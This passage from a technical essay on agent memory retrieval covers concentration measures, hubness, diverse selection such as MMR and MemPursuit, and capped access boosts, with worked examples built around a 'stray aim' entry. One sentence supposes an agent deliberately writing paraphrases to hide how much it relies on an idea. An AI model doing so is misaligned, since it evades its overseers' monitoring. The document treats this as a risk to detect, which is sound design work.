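Skewness is 1.94 in the example, and a high value means that a few counts lie far above the rest. It also depends heavily on the size of the store. If one entry accounts for every retrieval, skewness is 2.7 in a store of ten and 316 in a store of 100,000, so the two figures are not comparable.

Most of these measures overstate concentration when the log is short. If the harness chose among ten entries at random, the Gini would average about 0.48 after ten retrievals and 0.16 after 100, so a new store can look concentrated when nothing is wrong. An analyst can check for this by simulating random choices over the same number of entries and retrievals and comparing the real log with the result.

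### One idea in several entries

All of these measures treat entries as separate things, but an agent often writes down the same idea more than once. Suppose the top entry in the example is replaced by four paraphrases with 12, 12, 11 and 11 retrievals. The idea still receives 46 of the 100 retrievals, yet every measure now indicates less concentration:

| Measure | One entry for the idea | Four paraphrases |
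|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.604 | 0.395 |
| Share of the top tenth (one entry) | 46% | 20% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.275 | 0.116 |
| Effective number, from the Herfindahl index | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Entropy | 1.64 | 2.28 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Entries never retrieved | 10% | 8% |
| Skewness | 1.94 | 0.47 |

Splitting an entry's retrievals across multiple entries always lowers the Herfindahl index and raises entropy. The Gini coefficient usually falls too if the entry was dominant, but it can rise if retrievals were evenly spread before the split. For example, if three entries have ten retrievals each, splitting one into two entries with five each raises the Gini from 0 to 0.17.

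The harness can fix this by grouping similar entries and adding up their counts before computing anything. Putting the four paraphrases in one cluster restores the original figures. In the six-entry example from the start, plain top-3 retrieval gives A1, A2 and A3 a third of the retrievals each. The effective number is 3 if they are counted separately, but 1 if they are in one cluster.

The result depends on how entries are clustered. Grouping them by shared words misses paraphrases. Grouping by embeddings catches paraphrases but may also merge entries that only share a subject, such as an instruction to favour a topic and an instruction to avoid it. It is safer to compute the figures at several similarity thresholds and read the entries in the largest clusters.

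Counting retrievals by origin reveals concentration that grouping by similarity misses, where entries on different subjects all come from the same session, document or tool. If the four paraphrases and the entries with eight and three retrievals all came from one web page, that page would account for 57% of the retrievals. An agent could also write paraphrases deliberately to hide how much it relies on an idea.

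### How easily an entry can be retrieved

Access counts depend on which requests happened to come in. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, proposed measuring how easily a search system brings up each document across the whole range of possible queries. Their companion paper of the same year, *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, took the idea from transport planning, where planners measure how many jobs or shops people can reach from a given place. Its general formula is

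r(d) = sum over all queries q of o(q) · f(rank of d for q)

where o(q) is the likelihood of the query. In the simplest version, f is 1 if the document ranks within a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Another version uses 1/rank^β, so that a document counts for less the further down the list it is.

Suppose 60% of an agent's requests concern planning, 30% debugging and 10% travel. One entry ranks second for planning, first for travel and far down the list for debugging. With a cutoff of three, its retrievability is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. With β = 1, its retrievability is about 0.6/2 + 0.1/1 = 0.4.

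Retrievability can be calculated even for an entry that has never been retrieved, so neglected entries can be found early. The harness runs a fixed set of test queries on a copy of the store and leaves the access counts unchanged, because the measurement would otherwise add to the boost. Running the queries once with the access boost and once without it shows how much of the concentration comes from the boost. But the test queries have to resemble real ones. Most studies of search engines have used artificial queries of one or two words, which can distort the scores.

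Researchers usually summarise a whole collection with the Gini coefficient of its retrievability scores. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, argue that this can unfairly penalise a good system, because some documents are relevant to many more queries than others and a good system will retrieve them more often. Their topic-level version groups queries on similar subjects, computes a Gini coefficient within each group, and takes the minimum, average or maximum of these values.

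They tested five ranking systems on 8.8 million text passages and 101,093 real search queries, which were divided into 5,000 groups. The table shows results for three of the systems. BM25 matches words, SPLADE is a neural model that learns how much weight to give each word, and Mono-T5 reorders BM25's best results with a language model.

| System | Gini, all queries | Average Gini within topics | Highest Gini within a topic |
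|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.741 |
| SPLADE | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.580 |
| Mono-T5 | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.712 |

Of the five systems, SPLADE had the lowest overall concentration but the highest average concentration within topics. The order changed again for the most concentrated topic, where SPLADE was much less concentrated than BM25. The lowest Gini within a topic was the same for every system, so it doesn't distinguish them. Topic-level figures also suit an agent's memory, because memories compete for retrieval within each topic.

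### Hubs that need no feedback

Retrieval can be very uneven even without an access boost, because some vectors are close to a great many others. Researchers call this hubness, and they measure it by counting how many queries have each entry among their k nearest neighbours and taking the skewness of the counts. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found them in four systems that search for videos by description. Each system retrieved a few videos extremely often and others not at all.

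The cause is partly geometric. Points near the centre of a cloud are relatively close to all the others, and this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Lopez Fune (2026) showed this in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, using sets of 500 random points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions, drawn from seven kinds of probability distribution. The Gini and skewness of the neighbour counts both rose with the dimension, although the points had no meaning or history. Common text embeddings have between 384 and 3,072 dimensions. Real embeddings are more structured than random points, so the experiment shows the mechanism but not how strong it is in a given store.

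Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *HypRAG*, measured hubness in real text. They ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages, retrieved ten passages for each, and compared ways of combining the vectors of a text's words into one:

| Embedding method | Skewness | Passages never retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of a single special marker, in a curved space | 141.4 | 97.45% |
| Ordinary average of the word vectors | 71.3 | 74.30% |
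| The paper's own weighted average, in a curved space | 17.0 | 61.60% |

The last column makes retrieval look more concentrated than it was, because the queries had only 69,800 places to fill and so at least 30% of the passages had to go unretrieved. Purely random retrieval would have missed about 50%, and the best method was not far from that. With the worst method, about 2,550 passages filled all the places, an average of 27 each.

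The same paper gives an example of how a hub affects an answer. For a question about a guide to Samsung's voice assistant, one standard embedding model returned manual pages about picture quality and antenna connections. It returned these generic pages for every query in that dataset, so the language model could only reply that the context didn't mention the guide.

In an agent's memory, a hub is retrieved for unrelated tasks, and an access boost then raises its score. Vague, general entries may be especially prone to this, and a stray goal stated in broad terms could be one of them. Some retrieval problems may be detectable when an entry is written, since *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that embedding geometry alone can predict which items a system will have difficulty retrieving, before anyone runs a query.

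### What agents' memory traces look like

*Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies concentration in agents directly. It tests them mainly in artificial worlds, each a network of 100, 500 or 1,000 linked places. The six families of network range from ones where every place has a similar number of links to "scale-free" ones where a few places have very many. At each step, the agent moves, stores what happened, and uses retrieved memories to predict the next state. In one version the agent moves at random, and in another a language model chooses its moves.

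To find out how much retrieval itself contributes, they compared four retrieval designs for the random walker. The table gives the Gini coefficient of memory access on three of the networks, and the ratio of the highest access count to the median on the scale-free one:

| Retrieval | Gini, uniform | Gini, mixed | Gini, scale-free | Highest / median, scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 5 |
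| By recency | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 17 |
| Uniform among matching states | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 17 |
| By frequency | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 38 |

Across five network families, the Gini was between 0.29 and 0.35 without retrieval and between 0.44 and 0.63 when the harness favoured frequently accessed states. Access was uneven even without retrieval, presumably because a random walk passes through some places more often than others. On the scale-free network, the rules that didn't favour frequent states produced most of the increase, reaching 92–94% of the highest Gini. Favouring frequent states added little to the Gini but more than doubled the lead of the top entry, as the last column shows, so the Gini alone would make this preference seem almost harmless. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

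Accesses were also more concentrated in larger worlds. With 100 places, the top tenth of memories received 27–50% of the accesses, depending on the network, and with 1,000 places it received 79–80%. An agent's store also grows, so a rise in its Gini over several months may partly reflect the store's growth.

When the language model chose the moves, the top tenth of memories received 43.8% of accesses, slightly less than the random walker's 47.7%, but the counts within that group had a heavier tail, with extreme counts more common. The top-10% share can therefore fall even as the highest counts become more extreme. Song and Cai fitted a power law, in which the number of states with count N falls in proportion to N^−α, with a cutoff at very high counts. In three runs on scale-free networks, α was between 2.35 and 2.41, so before the cutoff, each doubling of the count made states about five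 times rarer. Two of the runs passed the test of fit and the third narrowly failed. Across network types, the scale-free, modular and exponential networks passed, while the uniform one did not.

The paper then uses this unevenness to save space in the prompt. Its controller ranks memories by relevance and by how well past transitions support them, then gives the memory at rank r space proportional to 1/r^τ. At τ = 1, the first memory gets twice as much space as the second and ten times as much as the tenth. High-ranking memories appear individually, and the rest are covered by a short summary. On LongMemEval, the controller used 24% fewer prompt tokens than a graph-based memory, with about the same accuracy.

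In an ablation, Song and Cai kept the amount of text almost constant and changed only how the space was divided. Tail error is the error rate on the less-visited half of the states.

| Division of space | Overall error | Tail error |
|---|---|---|
| By rank | 0.214 | 0.805 |
| Uniform | 0.236 | 0.861 |
| Ranks shuffled | 0.249 | 0.889 |
| Ranks reversed | 0.267 | 0.917 |

Treating all memories alike raised the overall error by about a tenth and didn't help even with rarely visited states, where a benefit might have been expected. This is evidence against making access as even as possible. It doesn't establish that an access boost helps, because the ranking included relevance and the test didn't separate out the effect of past use. The memories were also records of moves through a network, so none could contain a stray aim.

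### When demand is uneven

A high figure can be justified, because some entries are needed more often than others. A coding agent may need the test command every day but a note on an old database migration only once a year. *AgentIR* (2026) reports that for three types of question in LongMemEval, the median session containing the answer lies within the most recent 20–27% of the history. A retriever that drew evenly from the whole history would do badly on these questions.

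Azzopardi and Bache pointed out that a search engine that returned documents at random would have a Gini coefficient of 0 but be useless, while one that always favoured the right documents for a known set of queries would be highly concentrated but score very well on that set (recounted in Wilkie and Azzopardi, 2014, *A Retrievability Analysis*).

Wilkie and Azzopardi tested how concentration relates to performance by varying the settings of four ranking methods on standard text collections. The relationship was only moderate for conventional measures of relevance, but lower concentration clearly went with better performance on two newer measures that account for document length. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2017), they found that better-performing systems tended to make relevant documents easier to retrieve whatever the query, and noted that this probably increases the overall Gini.

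Neglected entries also need checking, since some may be useless. Wilkie and Azzopardi describe an experiment in which researchers removed up to 80% of the least retrievable documents from a collection without significantly hurting the performance of an older ranking method. However, the researchers measured the effect with the same method that had been unable to find those documents, so a better method might have used them.

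The useful comparison is therefore between what the agent retrieves and what its tasks require. One way to make it is to sort both queries and entries by topic. If Qₜ is a topic's share of the queries and Rₜ its share of the retrievals, the mismatch is

M = ½ · (|R₁ − Q₁| + |R₂ − Q₂| + … )

Suppose the entries with 46, 10 and 4 retrievals in the ten-entry example concern planning, those with 20, 8 and 2 concern debugging, and the rest concern travel. Planning then has 60% of the retrievals, debugging 30% and travel 10%. If the queries divide in the same way, M is 0. If 30% of the queries concern planning, 40% debugging and 30% travel, M is 0.30, and planning's share of retrievals is twice its share of queries. M uses the original user requests as the queries because retrieval can influence the agent's own searches.

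A perfect match between topics doesn't rule out lock-in within one of them. Entropy is useful here because it splits exactly into a part between topics and an average part within them:

1.64 = 0.90 + 0.74

The effective number of topics is e^0.90 ≈ 2.5, and the effective number of entries per topic is e^0.74 ≈ 2.1. Their product is the 5.1 calculated earlier. If the queries also divide 60/30/10, demand explains the uneven use of topics, but not why one planning entry accounts for 46 of its topic's 60 retrievals. There may be a good reason, such as a project plan that every task refers to, but this is the entry to read first.

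### Whether the same entries stay on top

Two stores can have the same Gini every month and be in very different states. In one, the leading entry changes whenever the agent starts a new project. In the other, an entry from the first week is still on top a year later, although the agent's work has moved on. To tell them apart, we can compare the m most retrieved entries from one period with those from the next:

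overlap = entries on both lists / entries on either list

If A, B and C lead in March and A, B and D lead in April, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Counting retrievals within each period is best, because lifetime counts make old favourites look more current than they are. An entry with 46 of the first 100 retrievals and none of the next 100 still has 23% of the lifetime total.

Some turnover in the top list is noise. Lopez Fune found that small changes to a query altered the retrieved list more often as the number of dimensions grew. Randomly splitting one month's log in half and comparing the two top lists shows how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed. The comparison should use clusters as well as entries, because an agent that keeps rewriting the same idea will otherwise seem to favour a new idea every month.

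High overlap is most suspicious when the mix of queries has changed and the leading entries are much older than others on the same topic. Even then, only an intervention can show that those entries have locked in. *Remembering Is Not Enough* replays a task once with a single memory and once with none, then compares the scores. One memory told an answer-checking agent to keep only the main director when a film lists several. It had helped with questions about directors, but the harness also retrieved it for a question about a film's composer. The agent accepted the correct answer without the memory but rejected the composer for not being the director when the memory was present, and an access count would not distinguish this harmful use from the helpful ones.

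## Selecting varied memories: maximal marginal relevance and related methods

Diverse selection limits how many places in the context go to one idea, such as the stray aim that filled three in the six-entry example. It may also improve the agent's answers, depending on how repetitive the store is and how many separate facts the task needs.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed the standard rule for search results and automatic summaries. The harness starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the entry i with the highest value of

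λ · relevance(i) − (1 − λ) · (highest cosine similarity between i and any entry already chosen)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty depends only on the chosen entry most similar to the candidate, and it is zero for the first choice because there is nothing to compare with.

At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so MMR returns A1, A2 and A3, just as top-k retrieval does. At lower values A1 still comes first, but A2 and A3 are then penalized for their similarity of 0.95 to it. For example, when MMR picks the second memory at λ = 0.9, A2 scores 0.9 · 0.80 − 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.625 and B scores 0.9 · 0.76 − 0.1 · 0.40 = 0.644.

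| Entry | λ = 0.9, second place | λ = 0.9, third place | λ = 0.5, second place | λ = 0.5, third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.625 | 0.625 (chosen) | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| A3 | 0.616 | 0.616 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| B | 0.644 (chosen) | – | 0.180 | 0.180 (chosen) |
| C | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.200 (chosen) | – |
| D | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The harness therefore retrieves A1, B and A2, in that order, at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.5 it retrieves A1, C and B, with C ahead of the more relevant B because B is slightly more similar to A1 than C is.

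In this example, MMR changes nothing when λ is above about 0.95. Between 0.87 and 0.95 the stray aim takes up two of the three places, and below 0.87 it takes up one. Below 0.38 the harness retrieves A1, C and D, so the least relevant entry in the store replaces B. Carbonell and Goldstein recommended starting with λ around 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewording the query and using around 0.7 to focus on the important parts. A harness that retrieves once per task at a fixed λ doesn't run that second query.

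At any λ above 0, MMR retrieves the most relevant entry first. It limits how many places the stray aim fills, but the aim still appears once in every context. Deleting A1 by hand would not help, because A2 would then be the most relevant entry.

### Other ways to build a varied set

A **determinantal point process** (DPP) scores a whole set of entries at once. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, use a common version. It starts from a matrix with one row and one column per entry:

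Lᵢⱼ = sᵢ · cos(i, j) · sⱼ

where s is an entry's relevance. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to the set. For two entries, this is

sᵢ² · sⱼ² · (1 − cos(i, j)²)

The pair A1 and A2 scores 0.042, while the pair A1 and B scores 0.326. Unlike MMR, the determinant also falls when an entry mostly combines the content of two chosen entries without being very close to either.

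Most systems, including the one that Brouillette and colleagues tested, build the set greedily, adding whichever entry raises the determinant most. In the example, this gives A1, B and C. A harness could instead draw a set of three at random with these probabilities. About 80% of the draws would contain exactly one A entry, 13% would contain two or three, and 7% would contain none, so random drawing is one of the few forms of diverse selection that sometimes leave out the top idea.

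**Farthest point sampling** comes from 3D computer vision. At each step, it picks the entry that is farthest from its nearest already-chosen entry. The basic method ignores relevance, so a harness starting from A1 would add C and D. *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-Context Task* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) adds a relevance term, which makes the method nearly the same as MMR with Euclidean distance in place of cosine similarity.

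**Topic quotas** divide the candidates into clusters and limit the number of places each cluster gets. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, combined such a quota with other measures in a memory for conversing models. Their harness first removes near-duplicates (entries with a cosine similarity above 0.93), which would leave only one of A1, A2 and A3. It then takes one entry from each topic cluster before filling the remaining space. It also reserves 45% of the space for memories from the last four rounds, 30% for those from 5 to 15 rounds ago, and 25% for older ones. Quotas are easy to understand and check, but they can give places to topics that the task does not need.

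The last method selects entries by **what the chosen set still lacks**. Feng and Fan (2026), in *Recall What Is Missing*, call their version MemPursuit. It treats the query's embedding q as something to rebuild from the embeddings of the chosen entries:

1. The harness chooses the entry closest to the query.
2. It finds the weighted average of the chosen entries' vectors that comes nearest to q. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1.
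3. It subtracts this average from q. The remainder, called the residual, is the part of the query that the chosen entries do not yet cover.
4. It adds the entry whose vector has the largest product with the residual, and returns to step 2.

With only one entry chosen, the average is that entry's vector, so a candidate's score is its similarity to the query minus its similarity to the first entry. MMR ranks candidates the same way at λ = 0.5 if relevance is cosine similarity, so the two methods then always choose the same second entry. They can differ from the third entry on, because MMR compares each candidate with the closest chosen entry, while MemPursuit compares it with a weighted mix of all of them. If we treat the relevance scores in the example as cosines, MemPursuit chooses A1, C and B, as MMR does.

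Feng and Fan prove that MemPursuit covers all the facts a question needs before it repeats any, under certain conditions. In the simplest case, entries about the same fact are identical, entries about different facts have a similarity of ρ to each other, and irrelevant entries are less relevant than all the needed ones. If the question needs h facts, the guarantee holds as long as their relevance scores differ by less than

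(1 − ρ) / (h − 1)

With ρ = 0.3, the allowed difference is 0.35 for three facts but 0.10 for eight, so the guarantee is weaker for questions that require more evidence.

### Variety within one query and over time

Apart from the random draw, none of these rules uses a record of what the harness retrieved before. If the research assistant gets the same request ten times, MMR at λ = 0.5 returns A1, C and B every time. It never retrieves D, and if the harness adds an access boost, D falls further behind with each request.

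An existing boost can also overwhelm MMR, because the boost keeps growing while the similarity penalty cannot exceed 1 − λ. Suppose the harness has used top-k retrieval for twelve queries, adding 0.05 to the scores of A1, A2 and A3 each time, before the designer switches to MMR at λ = 0.5. A2 now scores 0.5 · 1.40 − 0.5 · 0.95 = 0.225 for second place, ahead of C at 0.200, and A3 takes third place with 0.220. The harness retrieves the same three entries as before.

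To spread retrievals over time, the rule needs a penalty for past use. Kong and colleagues fill the space left after their topic quotas with the entries that score highest on

w_div · (1 − highest similarity to the chosen set) + w_rel · relevance + w_rec · recency − w_used · ln(1 + u)

where u is the number of times the harness has used the entry before, and each w is a weight. The logarithm makes the first few uses count most. With w_div and w_rel at 0.5, w_used at 0.05 and no recency term, the formula ranks entries like MMR at λ = 0.5 with a small penalty for past use. If the harness chooses all three entries with it, three identical queries give:

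| Query | Entries retrieved, in order of selection |
|---|---|
| First | A1, C, B |
| Second | A2, C, D |
| Third | A3, B, C |

D finally gets a place, but every context still contains the stray aim, each time in different words. The log shows only one retrieval for each A entry because the penalty has spread retrievals across entries that express the same idea. To limit how often an idea is retrieved, the harness has to count past retrievals for the whole cluster of similar entries.

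The same applies to a cooldown. In Kong and colleagues' system, an entry that is selected in two successive rounds has to sit out the next two. While A1 sits out, A2 can replace it, unless the cooldown covers the whole cluster. (Exploration bonuses for rarely retrieved entries have a similar weakness.)

Kong and colleagues tested their retrieval rule in open-ended conversations between three language models, which tended to return to similar ideas. Over 200 rounds, the rule did not reliably widen the range of ideas compared with ordinary relevance ranking. Neither did the other twelve interventions, one of which switched off long-term memory. Retrieval was therefore probably not the main cause of the repetition, and the models may have been continuing what was already in their context. Varied memories don't guarantee varied output, but this experiment gives little evidence about whether they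 help when retrieval is the cause.

### Effects on question answering

Most measurements of usefulness come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using passages retrieved from documents. Wang and colleagues found that diversity helped there. In one test, they split each document into sentences, kept the 5% that ranked highest, and checked whether those sentences included the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they did 46.3% of the time with plain similarity, 50.4% with MMR and 50.9% with farthest point sampling. GPT-4's replies contained the right answer 40.4%, 45.8% and 46.8% of the time, respectively.

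Better retrieval did not always make the replies much more accurate. In a second test, the system searched a whole collection of documents instead of a single one. For questions about stories, MMR raised the share of selections containing the answer from 13.4% to 22.6% at the largest context size, but the share of correct replies rose only from 10.7% to 12.8%. On trivia questions, better retrieval made little difference, probably because GPT-4 already knew many of the answers.

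Wang and colleagues chose the settings that performed best on each dataset, so a designer who can't tune them may gain less. For MMR, the best λ was 0.55 or 0.6. The best rule also compared each candidate only with the last one to three sentences chosen, which can let a repeated idea back in even when it helps find answers. In the six-entry example, if MMR at λ = 0.5 compared candidates only with the last entry chosen, it would return A1, C and A2, because by the third choice it would no longer compare candidates with A1.

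Brouillette and colleagues set out to explain why earlier studies disagreed about diversity. Their main test used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two passages from different Wikipedia articles. The system chose five passages from a pool of about 100. In one condition, the pools were clean. In another, the researchers added many near-copies with the sentences in a different order. The table shows the percentage of the needed passages that each rule found, and the percentage of questions that a language model then answered exactly right:

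| Selection rule | Passages found, clean pools | Passages found, many near-copies | Exact answers, clean pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 78.7 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0 | – | 50.3 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 47.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6 | – | 41.6 |
| Greedy DPP | 69.1 | 72.1 | 45.9 |
| Spreading the passages out, ignoring the query | 45.7 | 50.6 | 36.0 |

All of these diversity rules did worse than plain similarity on clean pools. On pools with many near-duplicates, MMR at λ = 0.7 beat plain similarity by 22 points. The tuned version of MMR overtook plain similarity when between 0.12% and 0.30% of the pairs in a pool were near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95), which is only 6 to 15 pairs in a pool of 100 passages.

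The test was deliberately harsh, because half of the copies duplicated passages that the question needed. In a more natural test, the researchers cut the passages into overlapping pieces, as many real systems do. The effect was smaller but in the same direction. With the greatest overlap, plain similarity retrieved 75.0% of the needed HotpotQA passages and MMR retrieved 76.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four passages, plain similarity retrieved 73.2% and MMR 85.0%.

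Given these results, the default settings of some agents look risky. *DOVA* (Shen and Shen, 2026) describes a platform of cooperating research agents whose memory uses MMR with a default λ of 0.5. In the test above, that setting lowered scores by 20 points on clean pools.

Brouillette and colleagues also propose a gentler rule, which penalises an entry only if a more relevant entry is closer to it than the query is, with an adjustable margin. If the margin is zero, the rule retrieves A1, B and C in the six-entry example. On clean pools, its worst setting scored 3.9 points below plain similarity, compared with 30.6 points below for MMR's worst setting. But it was less effective against near-copies, finding at most 65.2% of the needed passages.

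### Effects on agents' memories

An agent's memory probably resembles the repetitive pools more than the clean ones. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (2026) points out that such memory is a single connected stream of interactions in which many passages are closely related or nearly identical. The paper's system groups the history, chooses groups that complement each other, and adds raw messages only when they reduce the answering model's uncertainty.

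Feng and Fan tested diverse selection on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. For each question, all methods chose from the same 200 memories, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged them. The baseline, which didn't use diverse selection, ranked memories by embedding similarity and word matching, with a bonus for matching names.

| Memories retrieved | Plain order | MMR, λ = 0.5 | MemPursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
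| 10 | 73.8% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 79.6% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| 50 | under 85.1% | 86.1% | 87.1% |

Here MMR beat the plain order by 3 to 4 points at the same setting that did badly on clean Wikipedia passages. Some of the gain may come from measuring relevance differently. MemPursuit's lead over MMR shrank from 4 points to 1 as the number of memories grew, because a larger context has room for both the repetitions and the facts missing from a smaller one. Feng and Fan tested MMR at only one value of λ, so a tuned version might come closer to MemPursuit.

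An example from LongMemEval shows where MemPursuit's gain comes from. A user asks how many years older their grandmother is than they are. The plain top ten memories included the grandmother's age and another memory about her 75th birthday party, but the user's own age ranked eleventh. MemPursuit selected both ages, and the model correctly answered 43.

With ten memories, accuracy on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts rose from 63.1% to 75.9%. Accuracy on questions about a single fact also rose, from 79.7% to 87.9%, perhaps because fewer repetitions left more room for the right memory. But with 20 memories, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 64.6% to 63.5%. In MemoryBank, one of four other memory systems that Feng and Fan tried, accuracy on questions about time fell by 4 points with ten memories.

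Scoring relevance more accurately can improve results more than selecting for diversity. With 20 memories, a neural model that scores each memory separately by reading it alongside the query reached 87.1%, compared with 85.1% for MemPursuit, but it took about 33 times as long to rank the memories.

### When ranking entries one by one is enough

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Agent Memory as Recommendation*, give a theoretical reason why scoring entries separately can work so well. Suppose that an answer's chance of success depends only on whether all the needed entries are in the context, that all entries are equally long, and that each entry v is needed with probability p(v), independently of the others. The best set is the one with the highest probability of leaving out no needed entry. This probability is the product of 1 − p(v) over all the entries left out, so the harness should take the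 entries with the highest p(v).

For example, suppose four entries have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 of being important, and there is room for two. If the agent takes the top two, the probability that it leaves out nothing important is (1 − 0.4) · (1 − 0.3) = 0.42. Replacing the second entry with the third lowers this to (1 − 0.5) · (1 − 0.3) = 0.35, and a diversity penalty can't improve on the top two.

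Repeated facts break the assumption that each memory's usefulness is independent of the others. If memories A1 and A2 contain the same fact, the model no longer needs A2 for that fact once A1 is in the context, however relevant A2 is on its own.

Zhang and Sun built a system on this argument, AgentMemRec, which has no diversity term. It gathers 128 messages from past conversations, scores them with a small trained model, and fills a 2,700-token context in order of score. Its ten signals include similarity to the question, a message's age and length, and whether the user wrote it. On LongMemEval questions with evidence in at least two sessions, 94% of its contexts contained all the evidence. With Qwen3-32B writing the answers, it was 10 to 26 points more accurate than five other memory and selection systems. These results show that good separate scores can be enough, but the comparison did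 not include MMR, so adding diversity might still help.

Qwen's accuracy was 37 to 64 points lower, depending on the system, when the context lacked a needed message. A diversity rule that pushes out one needed message can therefore lower accuracy much more than a few wasted places in the context would.

The argument began to fail when the evidence was spread over three or more sessions, where AgentMemRec's share of complete contexts dropped to 83%. Even in complete contexts, the other messages affected the answer. Zhang and Sun took contexts with all the evidence and filled the remaining space with messages that ranked highly but were not needed. Accuracy with Qwen fell by 17.7 points overall, and by 39.4 points for questions with evidence in three or more sessions. Random messages of the same length lowered it by only 7.0 points overall. A newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lost only 4.7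 points with the high-ranking messages and had no measurable loss with the random ones.

### When similar entries belong together

Some tasks need several entries that resemble each other. To answer one LongMemEval question, an agent must count the film festivals the user has attended. The evidence is in six messages from three sessions, and an agent that misses one will probably get the count wrong. AgentMemRec retrieved all six. MMR would lower the score of each festival after the first because of its similarity to the first. Carbonell and Goldstein themselves considered ranking by relevance alone the right choice when there are few relevant documents or when the user needs to find nearly all of them.

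Corrections are another problem, because a note and its correction often differ by only a word or two. Suppose someone adds an entry telling the research assistant to stop favouring the unwanted topic, and the entry has a relevance of 0.81 and a similarity of 0.90 to A1. At λ = 0.5, it scores −0.045 for second place and is left out, while the stray aim stays in. An entry unlike anything else in the store receives almost no penalty, whether or not it is useful. A harness should therefore link a correction to the entry it corrects, and retrieve both or only the correction.

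Brouillette and colleagues offer a way to decide for each query whether to diversify. The harness first runs plain top-k retrieval and computes the effective number of distinct entries retrieved. This number is e raised to the entropy, as for access counts, but with the eigenvalues of the entries' similarity matrix, divided by k, as the shares. The harness switches to MMR only if the number is lower than the number of separate facts the query needs. The effective number is 1.2 for A1, A2 and A3 and 2.7 for A1, B and C, so a question that needs two facts would trigger MMR in the first case but not in the second.

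On HotpotQA, this rule stayed within 0.7 points of plain similarity when there were few near-copies and within 0.3 points of MMR when there were many. The researchers took the number of needed facts from the dataset's labels, but a deployed agent would have to estimate it.

If a query needs only one fact, the rule never switches to MMR, because the effective number cannot be lower than 1, so the stray aim would keep all three places in the example. Skipping MMR makes sense for answering questions, since repetition does little harm once the fact is in the context, but an agent that reads the same unwanted goal three times may give it more weight. To prevent this, a designer could apply mild MMR to every query. On clean pools, λ = 0.9 reduced passages found by 0.7 points and exact answers by 0.5 points. In the six-entry example, it reduces the stray aim's places from three to two.

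## Limiting the boost that retrieval earns

Selecting varied entries limits how much of a single context an idea can fill. But a growing access boost eventually outweighs the similarity penalty, as it did after twelve queries in the six-entry example. A designer can prevent this by limiting the boost.

### Four ways to count past retrievals

The table compares four rules for turning an entry's access count n into an addition to its score. The constants are examples, but their sizes are typical for relevance scores between 0 and 1.

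| Rule | Formula | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 · n | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Logarithmic | 0.05 · ln(1 + n) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Hard cap | the smaller of 0.01 · n and 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No boost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 50 retrievals, the linear rule adds 0.50, more than twice the gap between the most and least relevant entries in the six-entry example. After 100, the boost outweighs any possible difference in relevance. The logarithmic rule adds 0.20 after 50 retrievals and reaches 0.50 after about 22,000.

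However, the logarithmic boost is larger than the linear one for the first 13 retrievals. It therefore helps early entries most while the store is nearly empty, when luck matters most. It also has no upper limit, although it grows so slowly that few entries would ever receive a large boost. Only the hard cap limits both the early and the late boost.

### What a cap guarantees

Suppose that an entry's score is its relevance r plus a boost B, and that B always lies between 0 and a cap b. Entry X outranks entry Y when

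r(X) + B(X) > r(Y) + B(Y)

which is the same as

r(Y) − r(X) < B(X) − B(Y) ≤ b

X can therefore displace a more relevant entry only if their relevance differs by less than b, however often the harness has retrieved X. By the same reasoning, every entry in the top k has a relevance at most b below that of the entry that would rank k-th on relevance alone.

In the six-entry example, A3's lead over B grew by 0.05 with every query. With the boost capped at 0.05, the lead stops growing at 0.08. B still doesn't enter the context for this query, but it remains available for others. If the user rewords the request so that B's relevance is 0.80 and A3's is 0.74, B will always rank above A3. Without the cap, A3 would rank above B after two earlier retrievals.

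The cap also limits which entries can outrank others. B's relevance is only 0.03 below A3's and 0.04 below A2's, so B could outrank either one if it had earned the full boost on other tasks and they had earned none. It could not outrank A1, whose relevance is 0.06 higher. C's relevance is 0.09 below A3's, so C can't enter the top three for this query.

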